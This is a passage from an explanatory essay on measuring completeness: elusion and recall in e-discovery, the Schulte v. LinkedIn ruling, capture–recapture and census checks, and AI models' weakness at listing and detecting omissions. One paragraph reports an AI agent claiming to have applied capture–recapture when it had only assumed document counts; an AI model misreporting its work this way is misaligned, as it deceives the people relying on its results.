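The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded items that should have been kept. It is 2 percent for the filter and 2.5 percent (400 out of 16,000) for the AI system. Over all 96,000 complaints that aren't on the list, it is 2.1 percent.

The list with 2.1 percent elusion lacks 36 percent of the population, so its elusion rate doesn't mean that it is 98 percent complete. Elusion divides the omissions by the number of discarded items, which is huge, while recall compares them with the number of items that belong. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 5 percent elusion and 55 percent recall. At the regulator, an AI system that returned an empty list would have an elusion rate of only 5.6 percent, because only 5.6 percent of the complaints belong on the list.

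The official can still use elusion by converting it to a count. Two percent of 80,000 is 1,600 omissions, which can go into the recall formula with the 3,600.

The formula must also include the 400 omissions among the complaints that the AI system rejected, which some reviewers leave out. If the official samples only the filter's discards and assumes the AI system's decisions are correct, estimated recall is 4,000 out of 5,600, or 71 percent. This estimate is too high because it counts 400 wrong entries as right and leaves out 400 omissions.

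This shortcut is common in legal review, where software often ranks documents and people judge those at the top. The only sample then comes from the low-ranked documents that nobody read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, works through an invented case with five million documents. The shortcut gives a recall of 76 percent. Also sampling the documents that reviewers had accepted and rejected lowers the estimate to 37 percent, mostly because the reviewers had wrongly rejected an estimated 300,000 documents.

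In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive about opioids. In one, software ranked documents for a team of 24 people. A sample of the software's discards contained nothing relevant, so the software reported a recall of 100 percent. An expert then labelled a random sample of the whole collection blind. Measured against those labels, the review had found 64 percent of the relevant documents. The study, as quoted by ACEDS, attributes the difference to documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, which a sample of the software's discards could not include. The other review, which used Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR, did better on this measure and found 88 percent, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*.

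### How precise the answer is

The drawback of the single sample of 2,500 letters is that about 2,000 of them come from the filter's discards and only about 100 from the list, regardless of where the official most needs to look. Grossman and Cormack sample each pile separately. They take 400 documents from the output, 400 that human reviewers rejected, 1,600 that the software excluded and 1,600 that the keywords excluded, then shuffle them together for blind reading. Multiplying each pile's hit rate by its size gives a count of its hits, and these counts go into the recall formula. This takes more arithmetic, but it also shows which step lost the documents.

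Ahmadia and colleagues prefer one random sample for most cases because it is simpler. They instruct users to draw it from all the documents that were part of the review, but a careless reader could take that to exclude documents a filter had already removed. Grossman and Cormack list the documents discarded by keyword as a separate group.

Suppose the official reads 1,500 of the 80,000 discarded complaints and finds 30 that report brake failure. That is 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 2.8 percent, so the filter lost between about 1,120 and 2,270 brake-failure complaints. With the other counts held fixed, end-to-end recall is between 3,600 / (4,000 + 2,270) and 3,600 / (4,000 + 1,120), or roughly 57 to 70 percent.

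The other counts also come from samples, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. If the 3,600 is estimated from the 200 entries the official vouched for, and the 400 from reading 400 of the AI system's rejects, the interval widens by just under one percentage point on each side. Most of the uncertainty comes from the filter's discards, because each hit there represents 53 complaints.

Lawyers sometimes ask for a sample of about 2,400 documents because an online calculator gives a margin of "plus or minus 2 percent" for that size. Grossman and Cormack call this a fallacy. The 2 percent is a share of the whole pile of 80,000, so the margin is 1,600 documents, as large as the number of omissions the official is trying to estimate. The actual margin is usually narrower when hits are scarce, but nobody can calculate it until the readers have finished.

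None of these intervals allows for mistakes by the readers, and even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate when few of the letters are relevant. Suppose the readers wrongly accept one in every 100 letters that are about something else. In a sample of 1,500 letters, that adds about 15 false hits to the 30 real ones. The estimate of what the filter lost rises from 1,600 to 2,400, and estimated recall falls from 64 to 56 percent. A second person can catch the false hits by rereading only the 45 accepted letters. Finding the letters that the first reader wrongly rejected would mean rereading the other 1,455.

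Recall also weights every omission equally. Grossman and Cormack suggest that 70 percent or more of the relevant documents in a typical case are much alike and perhaps only marginally important, while a few unusual ones matter a great deal. They would call a review deficient if it systematically missed the unusual ones, even if its recall was high. The official should therefore read the 30 missed letters as well as count them. If most of them describe a pedal going to the floor, the filter is missing almost all the letters about one kind of failure, and the regulator can fix that by adding "pedal" to the search.

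### Why rare items defeat random sampling

Sometimes the readers find nothing at all in the discards, and this too leaves an uncertainty. If a fraction *p* of a large pile belongs, the chance that a sample of *n* items contains none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. After finding nothing in *n* items, then, one can be 95 percent confident that the true fraction is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (For a sample of 1,600 it gives 0.19 percent. Grossman and Cormack give 0.23 percent, because their calculation uses the upper end of a two-sided interval.)

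If a sample of 1,500 discarded complaints contained no brake failures, the filter would have lost at most about 160 brake-failure complaints. Recall would then be at least 87 percent, assuming the other counts were right.

Suppose the regulator instead wants complaints in which the brakes failed because of one faulty batch of valves, and the AI system has found 12. If the same sample again finds no omissions, there could still be up to 160 in the whole source, so recall could be anywhere from 7 to 100 percent. Ruling out a larger number of omissions hardly helps when the category is this small.

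Grossman and Cormack use cancer diagnoses to illustrate the problem. About 617 Canadians are diagnosed with cancer on an average day. A survey that asked 2,400 people whether they had been diagnosed that day would almost certainly find nobody, and would show only that the total number of diagnoses was below about 57,000.

If a type of item occurs once in 100,000 and the source holds many millions of items, readers need a sample of about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The regulator's file of 100,000 letters would contain just one such complaint, and the official would have to read 95,000 letters for a 95 percent chance of finding it. That one hit would prove only that such complaints exist. Estimating recall to within five points takes hundreds of hits, so at this rate readers would have to read tens of millions of items.

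Recall estimates can be imprecise even when relevant items are much more common than that. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a collection of 500,000 documents, of which 2 percent are relevant. Reviewers sample 1,500 discarded documents and find 10 relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67 percent, with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the total of 10,000 relevant documents as known, although that total was also estimated from a sample.

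When random sampling fails, the official can search the discards for the kinds of complaint that the system seems likely to miss, such as letters that mention a valve but no brakes. Grossman and Cormack recommend this and compare it to the way auditors pick items for testing. The search can find omissions that a random sample would almost never include, but its results can't be used to estimate recall because the official chose where to look. Comparing two separately made lists can sometimes provide an estimate, though this method requires its own assumptions.

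### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

The regulator can sample its mailroom's file at any time, but in a lawsuit, the side worried about omissions usually has only the output, while its opponent holds the source.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's Premium service accuse the company of monopolising a market. In May 2026 LinkedIn told them it would run 25 search strings on the files of 19 employees, then have Relativity's aiR judge the relevance of all 204,444 documents that matched. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that aiR would make the final decisions about relevance and people would check samples from each category. The regulator also applies its keyword filter before its AI system.

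The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search strings and make LinkedIn run aiR on all 19 employees' files. They also asked for figures on aiR's performance, including elusion estimates, an error rate and the number of people checking its decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests in an order docketed on 1 July 2026.

eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons at length. The plaintiffs said that the strings "artificially reduce[s]" what aiR receives, but they had not argued that these 25 strings were too narrow, and had raised no concerns when LinkedIn disclosed them. If they had shown that the strings were too narrow, their worry "might be warranted". Doing without the strings would also be expensive. The files of just two employees came to about 800 gigabytes, and LinkedIn would have had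 to process, host and review several terabytes. She ordered the two sides to discuss the strings, and the plaintiffs could come back if they failed to agree on changes.

She refused the performance figures for two reasons. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose that it was using software to filter out irrelevant documents, and LinkedIn had made that disclosure. The request was also "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched. Courts dislike such inquiries and may allow them when the requesting party shows a specific deficiency in what it received, but "mere speculation" is not enough. The only deficiency the plaintiffs had named was the figure of 204,444 documents, and she held that a number alone did not justify an audit.

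Lawyers who defend companies have welcomed the ruling. Holland & Knight (2026) argue that companies use AI to make discovery cheaper, and that opponents shouldn't treat its use as a reason for more searching. Davies, Wenzel and Guruli (2026), in *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, say that a good review has quality checks at every stage, which make an intrusive audit afterwards unnecessary. The law also requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and a company that had to defend its error rates in every case might spend more arguing about the search than doing it.

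Critics can reply that the plaintiffs had no way to meet the court's standard. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the party holding the documents can measure elusion. To show that the search strings were too narrow, the plaintiffs would have needed to know what was in the documents the strings excluded, and LinkedIn had those documents.

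Both sides have a point, partly because the plaintiffs asked for the wrong things. The judge's argument about cost is strong against running aiR on several terabytes, but much weaker against sampling. Under Grossman and Cormack's protocol, LinkedIn would have had to read 1,600 of the documents that the search strings discarded, less than 1 percent of the number it was already giving to aiR. It had presumably already made the files searchable to run the strings. The accounts of the order mention no request for such a sample. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* explains that the plaintiffs requested elusion estimates for the documents that aiR had rejected. At best, those estimates would have revealed recall among the documents that the strings had kept, the equivalent of the regulator's 90 percent, but the plaintiffs' main complaint was about the strings themselves.

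One precedent Judge Beeler relied on to allow the strings was *In re Biomet*, a 2013 case in which the court accepted a keyword filter applied before the software because the filter had missed a "comparatively modest number of documents". Grossman and Cormack note that the filter's estimated recall was only about 60 percent. The later steps could not recover documents the filter had excluded, so the recall of the whole review could not have been higher than the filter's.

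Other courts have put the burden on the company that does the searching. ACEDS reports that judges in lawsuits over insulin prices and over sexual assaults by Uber drivers rejected plans to check the software with an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from all the piles. The judge in the insulin case was reluctant to impose a method, but held that the company had to show its own was reasonable. Parties can also agree on disclosure in advance. The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in the same federal district as the LinkedIn case, agreed to share elusion rates and to let the requesting side sample what a filter had excluded, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). The terms the LinkedIn plaintiffs negotiated in 2023 required much less.

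A party without such an agreement has to look for gaps from outside, for example by checking the documents it received against those from other companies, or by looking for emails that mention an attachment nobody produced. A missing attachment may count as a specific deficiency and persuade a judge to order further production, but it doesn't show how many relevant documents the search strings removed.

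## What can be estimated when no complete list exists?

The regulator could sample its mailroom's file because the file contained every complaint. No such file exists for brake failures on the road, because some drivers go to a garage, some claim on their insurance, and some do neither. There is also no complete list of all the studies on a medical question or all the accidents of a certain kind. Without a complete list, an evaluator can't draw a random sample from the whole population, but can sometimes compare two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are missing from both.

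Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the biologists probably marked about a tenth of the lake's fish the first time. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture, but *overlap estimate* is a plainer name when it is used on lists.

The version for records of people goes back to *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates and the Extent of Registration* (Chandra Sekar and Deming, 1949). According to the All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, where Chandra Sekar taught biostatistics, it estimates the number of births or deaths by comparing two systems, such as an official register and a survey.

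### Deriving the estimate

Suppose a region had 1,000 brake failures last year (*N*), but nobody knows the total. A garage association has a list of 800 (*n₁*), an insurers' association also has a list of 800 (*n₂*), and 640 failures are on both (*m*).

If being on the insurers' list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the garages' list, the garages should have recorded the same share of the insurers' failures as of all failures:

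m / n₂ = n₁ / N

Rearranging gives

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (800 × 800) / 640 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 960 different failures (800 + 800 − 640), so the combined list is 96 percent complete and 40 failures are on neither list.

The formula also assumes that both lists cover the same region and year, that every entry is a real brake failure, and that the official can tell when two entries describe the same failure. If the official overlooks 32 of the 640 matches, perhaps because a garage and an insurer spelled a name differently, the estimate rises to 1,053. If each list has 80 false entries on top of its 800 real ones, and none of the false entries match, it rises to 1,210. The official can reduce both errors by reading the entries carefully, but can't tell from the two lists alone whether they are independent.

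### Failures that neither list can reach

Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 drivers fixed their own brakes and never made a claim, so neither association could have heard of them. Each list still has 800 failures, which is eight ninths of the other 900. If the lists are independent among those 900, they share about 711 failures.

| | Independent lists | 100 failures invisible to both |
|---|---|---|
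| True number of failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| On each list | 800 | 800 |
| On both lists | 640 | 711 |
| On at least one list | 960 | 889 |
| Estimated number of failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Apparent completeness of the combined list | 96% | 99% |
| True completeness of the combined list | 96% | 89% |

The combined list has become less complete but looks more complete, because the two lists overlap more. The official cannot detect this from the counts, since two independent lists would produce the same counts in a region with only 900 failures. The usual 95 percent interval, about 893 to 907, allows for chance in the overlap but not for dependence between the lists, so it makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

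The lists can be dependent even if every failure has some chance of being listed and the associations never communicate. Suppose half of the 1,000 failures happened in new cars and each had a 90 percent chance of being on each list, while the other half happened in old cars and had a 50 percent chance. Each list then has 700 failures, the lists share 530, and the estimate is 925. The estimate is too low because new cars are over-represented on both lists, which inflates the overlap. If the official applies the formula to new and old cars separately, it gives 500 for each, and the total is correct. But this works only for differences that the official has thought of and that appear in the records.

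The estimate can also be too high. If insurers send their customers to workshops that don't report to the garage association, the lists will overlap too little. Two lists of 800 drawn from 1,000 items must share at least 600, so the estimate can't exceed 1,067. If the lists are identical, it falls to 800. I expect underestimates to be more common in practice, because everyone tends to record dramatic failures and leave out mild ones.

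 If so, the official should treat the result as a minimum for the population, and the apparent completeness as a maximum.

An official who suspects dependence can at least calculate how much it would matter. In the table's right-hand column, about 89 failures are only on the garages' list and 89 only on the insurers'. The formula implies that

(89 × 89) / 711 ≈ 11

failures are on neither. If being on one list multiplied a failure's odds of being on the other by ten, the official would have to multiply the 11 by ten as well. That gives about 111, which is the true number here. The two lists can't supply the ten, so it has to come from somewhere else.

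### How the US census checks itself

The U.S. Census Bureau has checked its count with a separate survey since 1950. *The Post-Enumeration Survey* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2021) describes the 2020 version, in which staff listed homes and people from scratch in about 10,000 blocks. They asked who had lived in each home on 1 April 2020, then looked for those people in the census. Kennel and Cantwell (2021), in *2020 Census*, call the census records in those blocks the "capture" and the survey the "recapture".

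The Census Bureau took steps to keep its Post-Enumeration Survey independent of the 2020 census. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the survey's staff made their own list of addresses instead of using the census address file, because a house missing from that file would then have been missing from both the census and the survey. When interviewers went back to check census records, they didn't tell households whom the census had counted. The bureau also corrects for duplicates and false records, and allows for differences between groups such as owners and renters.

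The table combines the net errors in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) with the omission rates reported by the National Academies. A minus sign means the census counted too few people.

| Group | Net error | Share of people omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.24% | 5.8% |
| Non-Hispanic White | +1.64% | 3.5% |
| Asian | +2.62% | 3.5% |
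| Black | −3.30% | 10.2% |
| Hispanic | −4.99% | 10.5% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native, on reservations | −5.64% | 13.5% |

The survey found 18.8 million omissions, yet the error in the national total was too small to distinguish from zero. Duplicates, other false records and imputed people (records the bureau filled in statistically) offset nearly all of the omissions. Someone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the census missed almost nobody.

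The pandemic delayed the survey's interviews, and some took place almost a year after the date they asked about. Interviewers failed to get an interview at 16.8 percent of the occupied homes they tried, compared with 3.6 percent in 2010. The published margins of error account only for sampling, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### People whom both the census and the survey miss

Using separate staff and address lists doesn't make the households' answers independent. Parents who leave a baby off the census form may well leave the baby out again when an interviewer calls. The bureau can check for such omissions with *demographic analysis*, which estimates the population mostly from records of births, deaths and migration, without asking any household who lives there.

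For children under five, the survey found an undercount of 2.79 percent, while the main version of the demographic analysis found 5.4 percent. In 2010 the two figures were 0.72 and 4.6 percent. The National Academies generally consider demographic analysis more accurate for age groups, and the low and high versions of the analysis differ by less than a percentage point for children. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the survey missed many of the same children as the census.

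Statisticians call this problem *correlation bias*, and they can partly correct for it among adults. Suppose the overlap estimate gives 1,000 women and 900 men in some group, but birth and death records show there should be 95 men for every 100 women. If the estimate for women is right, there should be 950 men, so the census and the survey both missed 50 more men than the formula estimated. After the 2000 census, the bureau found such a gap among Black adults and adjusted its official estimates of coverage. The correction will be too small if both counts also miss the same women.

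Not every disagreement means that people are missing from both. For men aged 18 to 29, the survey found an undercount of 2.25 percent, but the main demographic analysis found an overcount. Many people of that age live in college dormitories, which the survey leaves out, so the two methods partly measured different populations.

To correct an estimate of brake failures, the official would likewise need a figure that doesn't depend on drivers' reports, such as sales of replacement brake parts.

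### Overlap estimates in AI research

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) collected short instructions that improve a language model's results when added to a prompt. Nobody could list all such instructions, so the researchers used overlap to estimate how many they had not yet found.

They used a variant that works with repeated draws instead of two lists. If most finds are new, many more probably remain, and if most are repeats, the search has nearly exhausted what it can reach. With *f₁* for the number of items seen exactly once and *f₂* for the number seen exactly twice, the simplest form of the estimate for unseen items is

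f₁² / (2 × f₂)

This estimate tends to be too low, so it gives a minimum. For one pool of instructions, the estimated total was 337 when a small model proposed them and 1,061 when a more advanced model did. Leaving out one sampling run at a time changed the estimate of 337 to values between 159 and 498. The estimate also depended on which instructions counted as the same. When the researchers treated close paraphrases as different instructions, almost every instruction they found was new and the pool seemed endless.

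Spangher and colleagues say that their figures cover what their own sampling had yet to draw, "not what no sampling process could ever find". Likewise, an AI system that searches an archive ten times and finds nothing new on the tenth attempt may have found everything, or it may have run out of what its search tool can retrieve.

An AI system can also claim to have used capture–recapture when it hasn't. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent was told to use the method to estimate how many unique, high-value documents several sources held. The agent said it had done so, but it had just assumed that each source held about 100 documents. It reported 108 high-value documents, while the true number was 1,505.

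After a critique of its method, the agent tried again and measured how often documents recurred. In one source it made 450 draws and saw 391 different documents, 336 of them once and 51 twice. The formula adds about 1,107 unseen documents, for a total of about 1,498. The agent's overall estimate was 2,471, with an interval from 2,129 to 2,813. That is closer to the truth than 108 but far too high, and the interval excludes the right answer. It helps to ask for the counts behind such an estimate.

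### Known items from another source

A simpler check, which doesn't require solving the overlap equation, is to collect some items that certainly belong, from a source the search didn't use, and calculate what share of them the search found. That share is *m* / *n₂*, the left-hand side of the equation.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested the coverage of their own literature survey against the reference lists of the two most similar surveys. Those lists contained 83 papers that met their criteria, and their survey covered 79 of them, or 95 percent, with an interval of 88 to 98 percent. They call this relative recall and say that it doesn't estimate recall over all the relevant literature. In a smaller test, they ran web searches of a library of language-processing papers and found 10 relevant papers, 8 of which they already had.

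The six missing papers are proven omissions, and Lin and colleagues could add them. The 95 percent figure is harder to interpret. A paper that uses unusual vocabulary may be absent from all three surveys, and papers that appeared after the other two surveys can't be on their reference lists. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on what those surveys covered. They also found some of the papers in their own survey through reference lists. If those included the lists later used for the test, the selection wasn't independent and the 95 percent figure is too high.

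### Items planted in the source

The official can also create known items. Before the AI system processes the mailroom's file, the official writes 50 complaints about brake failure, adds them to the real ones, and later checks how many are on the list. Nobody has to read thousands of letters, and all 50 are known to belong on the list. The test also covers every step from loading onwards. If ten of the 50 are handwritten and all ten are missing from the list, the official has found a fault in how the platform loads handwriting.

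Planting requires a source that the official can add to, so it can't show how many brake failures drivers never reported. It is most useful for rare items. The official could learn almost nothing from random sampling about complaints involving one faulty batch of valves, but could plant 20 letters about such valves and check whether the system recognises those letters.

Planted letters may differ from real complaints, so treating them as a sample of the population can give a wrong estimate of its size. Suppose the system finds 45 of the 50 planted letters, or 90 percent, along with 3,600 real complaints. Dividing 3,600 by 0.9 gives a population of 4,000. The official could easily get this answer in the earlier example with the keyword filter, where the population was 5,600. Someone writing a letter to plant about brake failure will probably use the word "brake", so every planted letter would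 pass the filter that discarded 1,600 real ones.

Planted items are often easier to find than real ones because their author knows the definition and tends to write clear examples of it. A real driver may spend two pages on the dealer's rudeness and mention the pedal in the last line. The author also can't plant a kind of complaint that nobody at the regulator has thought of. Asking an AI model to write the letters may not help, since it may use wording that other models easily detect.

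Lin and colleagues also planted items, but to test for false entries rather than omissions. They mixed 143 plainly irrelevant papers into the set that two people were labelling. All 143 were eventually rejected, although the two people initially disagreed about 39 of them. Lin and colleagues note that such obvious cases don't show how well the labelling handles borderline ones.

The official can make planted letters more realistic by basing them on letters that the system really missed, some of which will turn up in a random sample of the discarded complaints. The official can change the names, dates and cars, print the letters, crumple a few, and scan them back in before the next run. If the system still misses most of them, the regulator knows that the fault remains. If the system finds them all, it can now handle the omissions that the official already knew about.

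## Can an AI model list what should appear?

An official who cannot sample the whole source may want to ask a second AI model for a list of everything that should appear. This task is *enumeration*, which means writing out every member of a set, and it differs from *judging* a single item. A good model shown one letter and asked whether it reports brake failure will usually answer correctly. To list every letter that reports brake failure, the model also has to find each one itself and decide when to stop, and its skill at judging doesn't help with letters it fails to find.

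### Fifteen words and a rule

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judging items with listing them, using questions with known, complete answers. The simplest test gave a model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter" or "ends in s". The model either answered yes or no for each word separately or wrote out all the words that fit. A short program worked out the right answers to all 240 questions, so the scores didn't depend on another model's output.

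The researchers scored both versions with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If five words fit the rule and the model writes four, three of them correct, precision is 75 percent, recall is 60 percent and F1 is 0.67. Only a list with every correct word and no wrong ones has an F1 of 1. In the table, Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from Alibaba, and "reasoning" means the model can write out its working before it answers.

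| Model | Judging each word (F1) | Listing the words (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 1.00 | 0.96 |

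The larger Qwen models were better than the small ones at both listing and judging, and the gap between the two scores stayed at about 0.29 from 14 to 72 billion parameters. The pattern was the same for questions about numbers, such as which of these are prime, where the Qwen models scored at least 0.94 at judging and at most 0.79 at listing.

Omission explains only part of the shortfall. In a follow-up test, 42 percent of the words that the smallest model wrote weren't among the 15 it had seen. The format also explains some of it. When three of the Qwen models had to tick or leave each of the 15 words, which removes the decision about when to stop, their scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 but were still at least 0.23 below their judging scores.

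The last two rows of the table limit the finding considerably. The main result is about answers a model writes without reasoning first. With reasoning on, a model can check each of the 15 words before it writes the list, and it probably builds the list from those judgments. This works when the rule is short and the model can see every candidate.

Reasoning was less reliable where no short rule existed. Chen and colleagues asked models to read a description of a program and write tests for it. A good set of tests accepts every correct program. On one standard benchmark, the Qwen models' tests accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, mostly because the models had worked out the expected results wrongly or invented requirements. Reasoning cut the gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.27 to 0.10 for Opus 4.8, but did not reduce it for GPT-5.1. Both models have since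 had successors, so the exact figures are probably out of date. The official's request is more like the test-writing task than the one with the 15 words, because no short rule defines a letter about brake failure and there are 100,000 candidates.

### Correcting somebody else's list

Perhaps a model that can't write a complete list could still correct one. Chen and colleagues tested this with answer keys listing the words that WordNet, a large lexical database, gives for a particular meaning. They presented each key in three versions: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two right words removed.

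The 7-billion-parameter model caught 71 percent of the wrong words but named only 10 percent of the missing ones. For the 14-billion model the figures were 86 and 15 percent. The paper's headline, that models detect wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as omissions, comes from these two models, and people shouldn't quote it as a general rate. The 72-billion model caught 86 percent of the wrong words and named 38 percent of the missing ones, a ratio of only 2.3. However, it also proposed more than five extra words for each key that had nothing missing, so it seems to have found more missing words largely by suggesting more words. (WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so a few of the extra words may have been right.)

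GPT-5.1 did the same exercise with the 15-word questions, where it could see every candidate. It spotted 94 percent of the wrong additions and 64 percent of the omissions, but it also proposed removals from 64 percent of the intact keys and additions to 54 percent of them. Subtracting those false alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

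A reviewer can remove a wrong entry by judging it, but has to think of a missing entry before adding it, which is the same task as writing the list. Repeated review will therefore tend to raise a list's precision and leave its recall unchanged. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in answer keys that AI models had written and then reviewed for a company's school-test questions. The errors in the keys included 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. This is weak evidence, because the AI evaluator that classified the errors repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts when given the same items again.

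The researchers also asked a model for its list ten times, pooled the answers and had the same model judge every word in the pool. The pools contained at most 55 percent of the right answers. The final lists were no better overall than a single attempt, partly because the models judged their own near misses badly.

### AI-written clinical notes with one known error

In an earlier test, AbsenceBench (2025), Fu and colleagues made the comparison about as easy as possible by giving models an original document and an edited copy side by side. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), models scored between 86 and 99.5 percent F1 at finding inserted text, and their scores fell by an average of 57 percent for deleted text. AbsenceBench attributes the drop to the way language models attend to pieces of text, since a gap leaves them nothing to attend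 to. Putting a marker wherever text had been deleted recovered much of the loss, but an auditor can't do this because placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

Fox and colleagues looked for the same weakness in medicine. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. A second AI model, the judge, may then compare the note with the transcript and flag problems. Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and he and his colleagues designed the main remedy they recommend.

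The same team's companion study, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31 percent of the 565 notes. Omissions made up 23 percent of the verified errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in earlier audits. Differences in the reviewers' standards could explain a gap of that size. When the team used the same model to re-review a fifth of the notes, it upheld 9 percent of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79 percent under a lenient one. Someone has to decide what belongs in a clinical note, just as the official has to decide about soft pedals.

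Fox and colleagues needed notes with known omissions to test the judges. They couldn't use doctors' own notes as the answer key, because an AI audit found that all 98 in the corpus differed from their transcripts on at least one important point. Instead, they had a model list the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes against those lists, and then made one change to each note, which produced 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, one note lacks the main statement of a fact, and in the other 202, one note has something added or altered.

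They tried eight judge designs, built from three choices:

- the judge checks only that the note is true to the transcript, or also whether anything important is missing
- it answers yes or no, or gives a score out of ten
- it answers once, or eight times with the answers combined.

The main measure was *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its intact version, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

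Even those scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where nobody has the intact version of the note. On single notes, the design that flagged the most notes flagged 42 percent of those with an omission and 32 percent of those without one. Rewording the instructions and running an automatic prompt optimiser changed how often the judges flagged notes, but didn't make them usable for detecting omissions.

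All eight designs ran on one GPT-family model with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on raised one design's score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs, and the same asymmetry appeared when the team ran two of the designs on a Gemini model. People may not show this asymmetry. In another group's test, which Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors, though the comparison is loose because the task was different.

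### List the facts, then check each one

The remedy that helped was to stop asking whether anything was missing. The fullest version works in four steps.

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the clinically important facts. On average it finds about 39.
2. A second pass drops duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by how much their loss would matter.
3. The judge takes each fact in turn and decides whether the note contains it. Facts that seem absent get a second look.
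4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

Auditors would recognise this as tracing. Each check in the third step is also a judging task, which models do fairly well.

The team's other method puts the same procedure into a single prompt. The optimiser had produced this prompt earlier, but the prompt worked only once the model had room to reason. The table compares both methods with two of the original designs on 293 notes with an omission and 112 intact ones.

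| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and completeness, score out of ten, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Truth and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact list, then one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists facts and checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The best method misses more than 60 percent of the notes with an omission. It does better on critical facts, where it flags 59 percent. The four-step version costs about 45 cents a note, ten times as much as the single prompt, but it names the missing fact. A doctor told to "check whether the note records the clindamycin allergy" has much less to do than one told only that the note scored nine out of ten.

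The last step matters because the rule about critical facts caught more flawed notes than flagging notes with a low share of the listed facts. On one subset, the rule caught 20.6 percent of the flawed notes, while a cut-off on the share caught 7.6 percent with the same number of false alarms. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the share, which averaged 95.3 percent for intact notes and 92.9 percent for flawed ones.

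Checking in this direction is a poor way to detect invented content, because a fabricated examination doesn't remove any true fact from the note and so doesn't lower the share of facts present. The four-step method's coverage score was only 0.66 on added or altered content, lower than any of the eight original designs. An overseer who uses this method still needs a separate check in the vouching direction.

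### How complete were the fact lists?

The method can't detect that a fact is missing if the list omits it too. Fox and colleagues tested their lists on 30 consultations they had written themselves, along with lists of the facts each note should contain. A model wrote new lists from the transcripts alone. Three of the model's lists failed an audit by other AI models, and the remaining 27 included 646 of the 650 human-listed facts, or 99.4 percent.

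This impressive figure seems to conflict with the finding that models enumerate badly. Part of the reason is probably that the model's lists were longer, averaging 42 facts to the human lists' 24, and a longer list is more likely to include any given fact. The same people wrote both the dialogues and the human lists, so the listed facts probably stand out more than they would in a real conversation. On 57 recordings of doctors talking to actors, the first version of the instructions produced lists with serious errors in 19 cases, including some that stated garbled audio as fact. After several corrections, the number fell to 4.

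The model also found 13 important facts that were missing from the human lists, in 7 of the 30 consultations. An output that matches a human list may therefore still be incomplete.

A consultation transcript is also short enough for a model to read in one go, so the 99.4 percent figure is weak evidence of whether a model could list every relevant letter in a file of 100,000.

### The omissions that still escaped

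The hardest omissions to catch were facts that the note still mentioned elsewhere. For example, a finding is missing from the examination section, but the diagnosis further down still relies on it. Of the 57 such notes, the four-step method caught none and the single prompt caught 4.

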